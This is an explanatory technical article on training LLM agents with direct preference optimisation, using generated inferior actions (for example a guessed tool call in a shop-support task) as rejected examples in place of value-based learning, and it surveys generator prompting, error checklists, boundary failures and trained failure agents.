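# Preference Optimisation of LLM Agents with Deliberately Inferior Actions as an Alternative to Value-Based Learning

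## LLM agents, value functions and preference pairs

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps. At each step it calls a tool, clicks on something or sends a reply, and it sees the result before it acts again. Training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate recordings of good behaviour. Chen and Yuille (2026) point out in *Agentic-DPO* that SFT alone shows the model only good actions, so it gets no practice in choosing the right action over a tempting wrong one.

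Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts, is one remedy. Much of it relies on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. An alternative uses pairs of actions instead. For each good action, a second model writes a deliberately worse one for the same point in the task, and training raises the probability of the good action relative to the worse one. This training usually uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023.

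### A shop-support agent

A customer writes to an online shop about a blue water bottle: it is the wrong size, please exchange it. The shop's agent has opened the catalogue, which lists five blue bottles, each with its own item number. It has not yet seen the customer's order. Three of the actions open to it are:

- look up the order, which shows the bottle the customer bought (right);
- call the exchange tool at once with an item number guessed from the catalogue (a plausible mistake, with the right tool, the right format and one invented detail);
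- cancel the order (absurd).

The setting follows the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a shop's database through tools. The shop allows only one exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot correct a wrong guess with a second exchange. The retail policy in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, also rules out guessing. It forbids the agent to make up information and requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to the database. All three actions appear in the tool list that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives for such a shop, although its cancellation tool works only on pending orders and its exchange tool only on delivered ones. The example drops this check on order status, so a cancellation goes through and ruins the exchange.

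When the conversation ends, τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database matches the single correct outcome and the replies contained the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can get a 1 despite a fault, such as skipping the customer's confirmation. An agent that made a lucky guess can also get a 1.

### States, actions and values

The *state* is everything the agent has before it when it chooses. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, define it as the full history of the attempt so far. With $x$ for the instructions and the task, $a_k$ for the action at step $k$ and $o_k$ for the observation that came back, the state at step $t$ is

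$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

In the shop, the state contains the shop's rules, the customer's message and the catalogue page. The order is not part of the state until a tool call retrieves it from the database.

An *action* is one complete tool call or reply. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model produces could also be treated as an action. *Digi-Q* (2025), which studies agents that operate devices, distinguishes the two levels and defines its actions as whole turns, as the shop example does. A *trajectory* is the sequence of all actions and observations in one attempt. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability the agent gives to each possible action in a state, and the *reward* $r_t$ is the score the agent receives at step $t$.

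The rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function of a policy gives the return to expect from a state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen if the agent keeps following $\pi$. A *Q-value* is the same average with the next action fixed:

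$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

The *advantage*, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Bhandari and colleagues note that when the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end and there is no discounting, the Q-value is the chance that the agent will complete the task after taking that action.

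Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop agent stands as follows.

| Action | Probability under the policy | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.29 |
| Exchange a guessed item | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Cancel the order | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.61 |

The guess has a Q-value of 0.20 because one of the five blue bottles is the right one. Weighting the Q-values by the probabilities gives $V = 0.61$, so the agent satisfies this customer about six times in ten. If it always looked up the order here, it would succeed nine times in ten. More generally, Bhandari and colleagues restate a standard theorem that a policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state does at least as well as the old policy from every state.

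That choice depends only on the ranking of the Q-values. The agent does not need to estimate that looking up the order is worth 0.90, as long as it ranks the alternatives lower. A method that learns from comparisons could therefore teach the agent to make this choice.

### What value-based learning asks of an LLM agent

For this comparison, value-based learning means any training that estimates $V$ or $Q$ and uses the estimate to choose actions or improve the policy. In *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly, for methods such as Q-learning that pick actions by their estimated values. They say actor–critic methods, in which a value-estimating network (the critic) guides the training of the policy, combine value estimation with policy learning.

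LLM agents can use value functions to choose actions or to guide training. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024), an additional language model learns Q-values, and the agent executes the action with the highest Q-value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses a critic to compute advantages during training and makes actions with positive advantages more probable, in small steps.

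Either way, the estimates have to come from experience, which LLM agents gather slowly. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with earlier game-playing systems, whose small networks could collect millions of steps quickly. In its measurements, a language model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds to reason and act once, so a million steps in sequence would take between 35 and 69 days. Running steps in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. With fewer samples, the critic's estimates become noisy, and Yu and colleagues attribute frequent training instability to that noise.

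Late rewards make the estimates even harder. If the shop conversation runs to ten turns and ends with a score of 0, the score doesn't show that turn three was the mistake. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a vicious circle that can follow, in which rare final rewards give weak learning signals, which produce poor trajectories, which earn even fewer rewards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes assigning credit across long chains of tool calls as a problem that is still largely unsolved.

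PPO also uses a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory for the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback and two for DPO.

This last complaint is now the weakest. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built critics from only the first two of a pretrained model's 28 layers. Compared with a full-depth critic, this cut the median time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by about 91% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and success rates rose on both. *Digi-Q* also puts its value functions in small layers added on top of an existing model. In late 2026, the cost of collecting experience and the delay in rewards are therefore better reasons to avoid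 value functions than the size of the critic.

Dropping the critic doesn't by itself remove those two problems. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, needs no critic because it scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, but the agent still has to make all the attempts. A substitute that needs less experience has to get its training signal from somewhere other than the environment.

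### Preference pairs and the origin of the worse action

A *preference pair* consists of two actions for the same state, or two trajectories for the same task, with the better one labelled *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*, or dispreferred. In the shop example, a pair might contain the state above, with the order look-up as the chosen action and the guessed exchange as the rejected one. The pair records which action is better, but not by how much. DPO trains directly on a fixed set of such pairs, so the agent doesn't need to act in the environment while it learns.

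The shared state matters for agents. Xiao and colleagues observe that when DPO compares whole responses, one mistake in a long chain of reasoning counts against the entire chain. A pair of actions at one state penalises a single decision, so whoever builds the pair has in effect already done the credit assignment that a critic would have to learn.

DPO removes the critic, but its results then depend on the quality and coverage of its preference data, as Zhang and colleagues note. Good actions usually come from expert trajectories, and rejected actions can come from four sources.

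- *The agent itself.* Chen and Yuille sample four candidate actions from the current agent at each expert state and discard any that they cannot parse or that amount to the expert's own action. Of the rest they keep the one to which the agent gives the highest probability. Nobody executes it. A rejected action of this kind is an *on-policy negative*.
- *A weaker model.* Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, paired answers from a model with 3 billion parameters with answers from a sibling half that size, and used the pairs to train a model with 8 billion. It matched Tülu 3, an open model whose makers had relied on far stronger models for their preference data. These were single answers to prompts, without tools or further steps.
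- *A prompted model.* A developer gives a capable model the state and the right action, and asks for an action that looks reasonable and fails. Geng and colleagues propose something close to this, targeted corruption of existing data, as future work.
- *A trained model.* Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, train a separate "failure agent" on pairs of failed trajectories. In each pair the failure with the higher reward is the chosen one, so the failure agent learns to fail narrowly. The main agent then trains against its output.

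An *adversarial generator* is a model prompted or trained to write rejected actions. "Adversarial" describes the model's role in training, not attacks on agents already in use.

A small experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how much the rejected answer in a preference pair can matter. Their starting model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. When they used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1. The model had learned to add headings, and it added far more than either example contained. For an agent, the choice of rejected action therefore affects what it learns, including things the developer did not intend.

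Some rejected actions are more useful for training than others. A *hard negative* is a rejected action that is close to correct and that the agent might plausibly choose. Of the guessed exchange and the cancellation, only the guess qualifies. With the numbers in the table, moving all the probability of cancelling to the look-up raises the success rate from 0.61 to 0.655. Moving the probability of guessing instead raises it to 0.855. The cancellation is a much worse action than the guess, but the agent chooses it so rarely that training it away gains little.

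### The recipe in five steps

With an adversarial generator as the source of rejected actions, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect trajectories in which a person, a script or a stronger model completes the task well, and split them into states and good actions.
2. Train the agent on these by SFT, then freeze a copy. The copy is the *reference policy*, against which DPO measures how far the agent has moved.
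3. Give the generator a state and its good action, and have it write an inferior action for the same state.
4. Check the pair, and throw it out if the inferior action is unusable, if it amounts to the good action in different words, or if it would work just as well.
5. Train the agent on the remaining pairs with DPO, and test it in the environment on new tasks.

The check in step 4 matters more than it may seem, because a pair can mark a sound action as wrong and teach the agent a false lesson. For example, asking the customer for the order number differs from looking up the order, but in some shops it would be equally sound. The filter that Chen and Yuille use would let such a pair through, since it removes only candidates that make the same decision as the expert. A value function trained on real outcomes has some protection against this error, because a sound alternative would earn its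 reward. Written pairs lack that protection and depend on the judgement of the person or system that checks them.

The recipe combines existing methods, including imitation of expert trajectories and DPO. In 2024, Song and colleagues published Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which pairs an agent's own failed trajectories with expert ones. Jung and colleagues used ETO as their baseline and added the failure agent. They also mention earlier dialogue systems in which a "negative agent" learned from a curated set of failures and then stayed fixed. Chen and Yuille contributed the comparison of single actions at a shared expert state, but they take their rejected actions from the agent itself. None of these works describes all five steps with a generator that writes one bad action at a time, so none can be credited as the recipe's origin.

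## How a second model is prompted to produce inferior actions

If a developer asks a model for a bad way to handle the water-bottle request, it might cancel the order, which is too obviously wrong to be a hard negative. The prompt therefore has to specify what should be wrong and what should stay right. Early methods produced bad replies in conversation. Later ones introduce controlled errors into a correct tool call or a good answer.

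### Opposite instructions and toxicity markers

In an early example, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) made two copies of each conversation that ended at the assistant's turn. It added a short note in parentheses to each copy, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. A LLaMA base model then continued both copies. *RLCD* automatically labelled the reply to the "harmless" copy as the better one, so nobody had to judge the replies.

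Yang and colleagues used the pairs to train a preference model and then ran PPO against it, so RLCD is a precursor to the DPO recipe rather than an example of it. Its rule for wording prompts still applies. The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the intended attribute and as little as possible in everything else, because any other difference can show up in the replies and the model can learn that too. Yang and colleagues found that keeping the wording similar was often more worthwhile than sharpening the contrast.

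The usual alternative was to sample two replies from one prompt and have a model judge them. In one example from Yang and colleagues, both replies helped the user to malign someone, and the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. Opposite prompts produce fewer such close pairs, and their labels are right more often. When a model with 7 billion parameters produced the data for both methods, human raters preferred the results of opposite prompts on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38 (the two scores add up to 9). With a 30-billion-parameter model the margin shrank to 4.71 against 4.29, which suggests that clear contrasts matter most when the judge is weak.

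A base model is also unlikely to refuse the harmful version. A chat model with safety training might, although a wrong item number is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) used the model they were training, rather than a second model, to generate the inferior replies. During SFT they mixed ordinary dialogues with about 8,000 that ended in an unsafe reply, and tagged the unsafe ones with a special marker. After that, given a dialogue and the marker, with no other instruction, the model produced a toxic reply in its own style. They reasoned that a model learns more from a bad reply it could produce than from one it never would. A modified DPO loss then pushed the model away from these toxic replies as well as from ordinary rejected ones.

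This can make the agent's own output worse. On a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, the model with the marker gave toxic replies 13.3% of the time after SFT, against 4.7% for a model that had not seen the toxic dialogues. Adversarial DPO reduced the first model's rate to 1.2%, while ordinary DPO reduced the second's to 0.1%. The advantage of Kim and Lee's method was that their model dodged the question less often, in 34% of its replies against 56% for the ordinary DPO model. They trained each model only once. With a separate generator, the agent never has to learn to write the output that it should avoid.

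A second model can also write both the preferred and the inferior answer. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) gave a teacher model a passage from a document, such as IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines, and asked it to write a question, an answer faithful to the passage and an answer that contradicts it. This produced about 164,000 preference examples from the guidelines alone, but adding DPO to SFT barely changed the win rate against the other methods. It went from 0.603 to 0.615 on the guidelines, and from 0.649 to 0.640 on a second document, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Answers that flatly contradict the source may be too easy to reject, as cancelling the order would be for a shopping agent.

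### A reply of the wrong type

Many of an agent's mistakes come from choosing the wrong type of action, such as answering when it should ask, or changing an order when it should look something up. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), which builds preference pairs from mistakes of this kind. Its dialogues allow two types of action, answering and asking a clarifying question. The generator, Gemini Ultra 1.0, receives the conversation and its background material and is told to reply with the type of action that the dataset's reply did not use. The dataset's reply becomes the chosen one, and the generator's reply becomes the rejected one.

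In one example, a user reading an article about materialism asks what materialism contrasts with. The article gives one contrast for explanations of reality and another for the broad classification of philosophies, so the right action is to ask which the user means. The generator instead guesses, as the shop agent did, and names idealism, neutral monism and spiritualism. Its reply is fluent and faithful to the article but may answer a question the user didn't ask.

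Chen and colleagues tested this approach on questions about financial tables, with a 7-billion-parameter model and only 50 training conversations. They measured how well the model chose between asking and answering, giving both types equal weight. SFT scored 69.0, and DPO on the generated pairs scored 74.8. A version of the full method that assigned action types at random scored only 63.2, so it mattered that each pair contrasted the right type with the wrong one.

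These pairs made the agent better at deciding when to ask a clarifying question, but its score for the answers that followed one fell from 43.5 after SFT to 40.5. When Chen and colleagues also sampled replies from the agent during training and simulated how each conversation would continue, the score for deciding when to ask rose to 82.2 and the answer score to 57.2. They suspect that the generator's replies had been too "easy" because the agent would rarely have written them itself.

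### Errors inserted into a correct tool call

For tool calls, the generator can start from the right answer and damage it. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, argue that most tool-calling errors belong to common types that a developer can list in advance, without paying for real calls. Their framework, HiTEC, has a general checklist of eight errors:

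- a wrong tool name;
- a missing required parameter;
- a parameter of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number;
- an empty parameter value;
- a redundant parameter that the request did not call for;
- an output format that a program cannot read;
- redundant text around the call;
- the wrong number of tools.

Each tool also gets its own checklist. A large open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the tool's description and fills in a template. The template covers six of the eight error types, leaving out wrong tool names and wrong numbers of tools. For each of the six, the model writes a user query, a faulty call, an error message and a note on how to correct the call.

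The same model then writes the negative examples. It receives the checklist, a user's query and the correct call, and is told to change the call so that it shows one of the listed errors and to return only the changed call. If the error is a redundant parameter, that parameter must appear in the tool's description.

In one pair, a user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The chosen answer calls two tools. The rejected answer makes the same two calls but adds "n: 4" to the area calculation, although only the other tool has a parameter n. The call is wrong, and it also breaks the generator's instructions, which ruled out parameters that don't exist.

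HiTEC's eight errors don't include a well-formed call with a wrong value, such as the shop agent's guess, so the guess would pass the whole checklist. A program could detect most of the eight by comparing the call with the tool's description, but it would need to know what the agent has and hasn't seen to recognise the guess as wrong.

Cui and colleagues took queries from a public collection of function-calling examples, labelled the original calls true and the damaged ones false, and trained on 12,000 samples. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, because they had found that DPO fails on pairs this similar.

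They scored models on whether the tool name and parameters were both right, and averaged the scores over five test sets. Training raised Llama3-8B from 48.3 to 69.6, Llama3.1-8B from 64.7 to 73.4, and Llama3-70B from 70.1 to 74.8. Without training, putting the checklists into the prompt raised Llama3-8B to 65.5, but it roughly quadrupled the prompt length in their cost test.

The comparison with untrained models doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because KTO also trained on the correct calls, and no model in the study trained on those alone. An ablation on Seal-Tools, one of the five test sets, comes closer. Four Qwen2.5 models averaged 50.5 without HiTEC, 79.0 with negatives based only on the general checklist, and 89.2 with the tool-specific checklists as well. The last gain, about ten points, comes from better negatives and is the strongest evidence in the study that the kind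 of mistakes a generator makes matters.

For the Qwen2.5 models, HiTEC is compared mainly with Hammer2, a family that other researchers had already tuned from Qwen2.5 by a different method. The comparison is therefore between two training methods, not between a model before and after HiTEC. HiTEC scores 11 points higher at the smallest size and less than one point higher at each of the other three.

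Cui and colleagues also tested multi-step tool use. They put the results of earlier calls in the context and asked the model for the next call, so the model's own mistakes never affected later calls.

| Model size | Tool name, Hammer2 | Tool name, HiTEC | Name and parameters, Hammer2 | Name and parameters, HiTEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.78 | 35.95 | 4.65 | 8.35 |
| 1.5 billion | 47.70 | 44.70 | 9.41 | 11.15 |
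| 3 billion | 32.09 | 54.67 | 5.55 | 14.00 |
| 7 billion | 43.03 | 58.15 | 17.24 | 14.65 |

HiTEC scores lower than Hammer2 on tool names at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the HiTEC model picks the right tool far more often than Hammer2 but scores lower when the call's parameters count too. Training raised Llama3.1-8B's score for tool names by almost 20 points, but its score for names and parameters together rose only from 10.8 to 14.1. No model in the test reached 20 on the combined score. Practice with damaged single calls seems to help an agent choose tools more than it helps the agent fill in parameters from earlier results.

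The same negatives also failed as training data for a reward model. When Cui and colleagues trained one on them and used it for PPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.4 on the Tool-Alpaca test set, compared with 59.2 with KTO. The reward model gave a high score to an answer full of formatting errors and stray code. Such a low score suggests that the run failed, so it is little evidence about PPO in general. But it does illustrate a risk of using error lists, since a model trained on a few kinds of bad call may not detect others.

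### A good answer with one requirement broken

To produce a mistake like the shop agent's guess, the generator has to break a rule of the task but keep the syntax of the call intact. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) develops a procedure for this. The paper uses the resulting pairs to predict which base models would respond best to further training and does not train on them, but a developer could use the same procedure to make training pairs.

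The procedure starts with a request and a list $R$ of requirements for a good answer. For the medical questions in the data, the list had about twelve entries on average. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 checks it against every requirement and explains any failure. The two models repeat this until the answer meets all of $R$. Gemini then writes another answer of about the same length that must fail every requirement in a chosen subset $V$ and meet every requirement in $R \setminus V$. GPT-4.1 checks the answer against both sets. If it meets a requirement in $V$ or fails one in $R \setminus V$, Gemini receives an analysis of the error and tries again.

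The size of $V$ controls the difficulty, and a single violation is the hardest to spot. Li and colleagues broke between one and five requirements per answer. The method needs a reasonably long list of requirements, and they dropped a set of medical questions that had only about two each. People who reviewed 100 of the finished pairs agreed with the labels in 92% of cases. The other 8% were disputed even though the generator was strong, the verifier was strict, and the task involved only written answers, with no tools.

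Assigning the requirement in advance also keeps the errors varied. A generator that chooses for itself may repeat a few kinds of error, as Yang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *DIARC*. They used ARC, a family of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. They gave GPT-5.4 a program that implements a puzzle's rule and instructed it to edit the rule into something as close as possible to its opposite. Running the edited program produced the rejected grid.

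With edits to 100 puzzles, Llama-3.2-3B went from 59.4% to 60.1% on a 400-puzzle test. It scored 59.1% with 200 and 59.6% with 400. Yang and colleagues attribute the dip to the editing model's habit of turning puzzles into a few recurring types, such as tracing an object's outline, which dominated the smaller sets. The explanation is plausible but rests on differences of one to four puzzles. With wrong answers from a fixed program, which sprinkled noise on the correct grid or swapped cells along its borders, Llama-3.2-3B reached 61.5%, higher than with any of the language model's edits.

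### A generator prompt for the shop

A prompt for the water-bottle example can supply the correct action, as HiTEC does, and name one rule to break, as in controlled degradation. The tools and numbers below are simplified and invented.

> Write one incorrect next action that a competent shop agent in a hurry might take in the situation below.
>
> Rules: (1) Use only facts that come from the customer or from a tool. (2) Before changing an order, describe the change and get an explicit "yes". (3) Use only the tools listed.
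>
> Tools: get_order(customer); exchange_item(customer, bought_item); cancel_order(customer).
>
> Situation: Customer C17 bought a blue water bottle in the wrong size and wants to exchange it. The catalogue lists blue bottles B1 to B5. The agent has not opened the order.
>
> Correct next action: get_order(customer="C17")
>
> Break only rule 1. Use a real tool and a real item number. Do not hint that the action is wrong. Return only the action.

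A typical output would be:

`exchange_item(customer="C17", bought_item="B3")`

The guess from the original example looks like a good rejected action. It also has a flaw that a quick reading might miss.

### Checking the rejected action

The easiest check is whether the call parses. A program can confirm that the tool exists, that all required parameters are present and that each value has the right type. The guess passes this check. HiTEC's negatives often fail it by design, because they are meant to train the agent to avoid malformed calls. A malformed call is useless in a pair meant to train judgement, since the agent could reject it without looking at the state.

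The two actions also have to be different decisions, not just different wordings. Two calls can list the same values in a different order, and two replies can ask the same question in different words. For tool calls, a program can standardise both and compare the tool and its values. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this to pairs of function calls, keeping a wrong call only if it parsed, fitted the tool's description, used the same function as the correct call and differed from it in the argument values. For replies in conversation, a second model has to judge. Chen and colleagues used a prompted classifier to decide whether a reply sampled from the agent was an answer or a question.

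The hardest part is establishing whether the rejected action is really worse. ACT relies on the dataset's annotations for this. If an annotator marked a turn as needing a clarifying question, a direct answer counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their work, because crowdsourced labels are often noisy and an agent can learn from them to ask unnecessary questions.

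A developer could test the guess in a simulated copy of the shop's database, but it could succeed by luck in a single trial, and the developer would throw out a good pair. Testing the guess against several different orders solves this, but uses some of the interaction with the environment that written pairs were supposed to save. Checking it against the shop's rules takes less interaction. The guess is wrong even when it happens to succeed, because it uses an item number that neither the customer nor a tool has connected with the order.

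A verifier would find the flaw in the generated action by checking it against the other rules. The call changes the order without an explicit "yes" from the customer, so it breaks rule 2 as well as rule 1. An agent trained on this pair might learn to ask for confirmation but keep inventing item numbers. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the verifier would send the action back with an explanation. A better attempt would ask for the "yes" but still be a guess, as in this message to the customer: "I can exchange bottle B3 from your order. Shall I go ahead?"

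However, this repair means that the chosen action is now a tool call and the rejected one is a message, so an agent trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer tool calls to messages, whatever the customer needs. It could also learn to favour answers of a certain length, or to avoid phrases such as "without checking", instead of learning which action is better. Li and colleagues therefore match the lengths of the two answers, and in RLCD Yang and colleagues kept the two prompts almost identical.

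A simple test for such cues is to train a small classifier on surface features such as length, tool name and punctuation, without the state. If it can tell chosen from rejected actions much better than chance, the agent can use the same shortcut. The usual fix is to add pairs from other states, in which the message is right and the tool call is wrong.

### Boundary failures

A rejected action can pass all these checks and still do damage. Wang and colleagues use the term *boundary failure* for an answer that breaks its instructions but would be a good answer to a slightly different request. One of their examples is an answer in correct Chinese that uses three bullet points when the prompt demanded two. The call to exchange bottle B3 is also a boundary failure, because it is wrong before the agent has opened the order but becomes right once the order shows B3 and the customer has agreed.

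Generators meant to produce nearly correct mistakes will tend to produce boundary failures, such as an exchange call in a state where it is wrong. DPO lowers the call's relative probability in that state. But the same network chooses the agent's actions in every state, so the call may also become less likely where it is needed.

Wang and colleagues tested this with failures from the model they were training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, not from a separate generator. For each usable failure, a teacher model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave a hint, and the student model wrote a corrected answer. The correction and the failure formed an ordinary preference pair. The teacher then looked for failures that would have satisfied a different request, and wrote that request as an "achieved prompt". Under that prompt, the failed answer became the chosen one and the correction the rejected one.

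A reversed pair qualified only if the achieved prompt read like a natural request and did not simply ask for a copy of the answer. The failed answer also had to be truthful, safe and complete, and the correction had to be clearly worse under the achieved prompt. From 2,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues obtained 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones.

They then took cases the model had not trained on and measured how much training had raised or lowered the probability of each answer. After DPO on ordinary pairs only, the model favoured the right answer 99.3% of the time under the original prompt, but only 6.8% of the time under the achieved prompt, where the labels swap. It had learned to reject certain answers almost regardless of the request. Including the reversed pairs raised accuracy on achieved prompts to 62.3%, and the model still ranked the answers correctly under every original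 prompt. Adding 282 copies of ordinary pairs instead made no difference. Reversed pairs made by mechanically altering the violated constraints reached only 32.9%, so the new prompt has to describe what the failed answer does.

Ordinary pairs also had the side effect of making outputs longer. On a test of instruction following, the average output grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 for reversed pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write more to cover more constraints.

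Their experiment with function calls most resembles the shop's setting. They trained one model on 342 pairs of correct and wrong-argument calls, and another on the same pairs plus 51 reversed ones. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the untrained model succeeded 55.7% of the time. Training on ordinary pairs lowered this to 46.1%, and adding reversed pairs brought it back only to 50.4%. On the retail tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, the untrained model scored 32.1%, ordinary pairs raised this to 43.8%, and adding reversed pairs gave 39.3%. Adding reversed pairs therefore does not reliably improve on ordinary pairs alone. The τ-bench results also show that training on a few hundred sensible-looking pairs of tool calls can make a shop agent worse at its job.

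The quality of the reversed pairs also depends on which model writes the prompts. In a blind audit of 200 pairs, a majority of annotators agreed with the intended preference in 99% of cases. A stricter standard also required the prompt to be natural and the failed answer to satisfy it fully. Of the prompts written by Gemini, 99% met this standard, compared with only 67% of those written by Kimi K2.6.

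In the shop, the reversed pair would come from later in the conversation, when the agent has looked up the order and seen that it contains B3, and the customer has agreed to the exchange. `exchange_item(customer="C17", bought_item="B3")` is then the chosen action, and looking up the order again is the rejected one. Each action appears once as chosen and once as rejected, so the agent can't predict the label from the tool's name or the length of the call and has to use the state.

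## Training the generator on failures instead of prompting it

A generator prompt stays the same while the agent changes. Suppose the shop agent trains on pairs like the one above until it guesses an item number in 2% of such states instead of 35%, and looks up the order the rest of the time. With the invented numbers from the shop example, eliminating the guesses would have raised the success rate by 24.5 percentage points before training, but would now raise it by only 1.4. The generator still produces guesses because its prompt doesn't reflect what the agent has learned. Some researchers therefore train the generator too, so that it keeps producing bad actions the agent might still take as it improves.

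### Do fixed generators go stale?

The clearest evidence for training the generator comes from a task without tools. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to spot claims that a source document doesn't support. A second copy of the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the unsupported claims. In one version of the experiment, they retrained this generator before each round, rewarding it for claims that the detector tended to miss, and in the other they left it unchanged. Both versions used the same total amount of reinforcement learning.

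The detector initially scored 82.5 out of 100 on a benchmark of 11 datasets, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. After one round of training, it scored 83.8 with the retrained generator and 83.3 with the fixed one. After the second round, the scores were 84.4 and 73.6, respectively.

Staleness alone would not explain a fall that large. If the fixed generator's claims had only become too easy, the detector should have stopped improving, not lost almost ten points. It may have overfitted to patterns in one small model's output. If so, the result counts against narrow negatives as much as fixed ones, and a larger generator with a varied list of errors might stay useful for longer.

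*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found much less need to adapt. A 4-billion-parameter model solved maths problems, and a frozen copy, prompted to reason badly (for example, as a "careless reasoner"), assigned a probability to each token of the solution. Training then penalised the tokens that the bad prompt had made more likely. The average score on four benchmarks rose by 7.8 points when the bad prompt took account of the model's latest solution, and by 7.3 when the frozen model wrote the bad prompt once, from the question alone. Bad prompts based on stored early solutions did worse, which Pei and colleagues attribute to the solutions being out of date.

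The two results are compatible. In Pei and colleagues' method, the solutions always come from the current model, and the fixed prompt only affects which tokens the training penalises. In the detector experiment, the fixed generator wrote the training text. A fixed prompt may therefore be good enough if the developer keeps applying it to the agent's current behaviour. Before training a generator, the shop could try the simpler step of collecting the agent's latest mistakes and prompting for variations on them.

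### A failure agent

Jung and colleagues train a generator for multi-step agents. They first run SFT on expert trajectories, then initialise both a target agent and a failure agent from the resulting model. Both agents attempt the training tasks, and the environment gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1, with anything below 1 counted as a failure.

The failure agent trains only on pairs of failures at the same task. For a task $u$, a chosen trajectory $e^+$ and a rejected trajectory $e^-$ satisfy

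$$r(u,e^-) < r(u,e^+) < 1,$$

so DPO moves the failure agent towards attempts that fail by less. The failures come from both agents. Jung and colleagues include the target agent's failures partly to keep the failure agent from collapsing into trivial ones.

The target agent then trains on a mixture of three kinds of pairs: an expert trajectory against one of the target agent's own failures, as in ETO; an expert trajectory against a near-miss from the failure agent; and a better failure by one agent against a worse failure by the other. An SFT term, with a tenth of the weight of the DPO loss, keeps the target agent close to the chosen trajectories. Jung and colleagues switch this term off when both trajectories are failures, since the agent would otherwise learn to imitate a failed attempt. The two agents take turns training for three rounds on WebShop and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation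 of school science experiments, and for five rounds on InterCodeSQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. Each benchmark has roughly 1,500 training tasks.

One ScienceWorld task is to grow a lemon. An agent trained with ETO planted the seeds in pots that held only water, then waited and looked around until the attempt ended with a reward of 0.25. The failure agent dug up soil, filled the pots, planted the seeds and waited until a tree bore a lemon, but it worded the final command wrongly and received 0.50. Compared with an expert trajectory, the failure agent's mistake was much smaller than the ETO agent's. The target agent trained with such near-misses later completed the task, although one example isn't enough to establish that they were the reason.

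### More failures, and some closer ones

To measure the failure agent's output, Jung and colleagues counted a failure as a hard negative if its reward was above 0.6. The lemon attempt does not meet this threshold, although they present it as a hard negative. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Source of trajectories | Successes | Other failures | Hard negatives | Hard negatives among all failures |
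|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ETO | 51.4% | 25.9% | 22.7% | 47% |
| WebShop | Failure agent | 39.6% | 35.4% | 25.0% | 41% |
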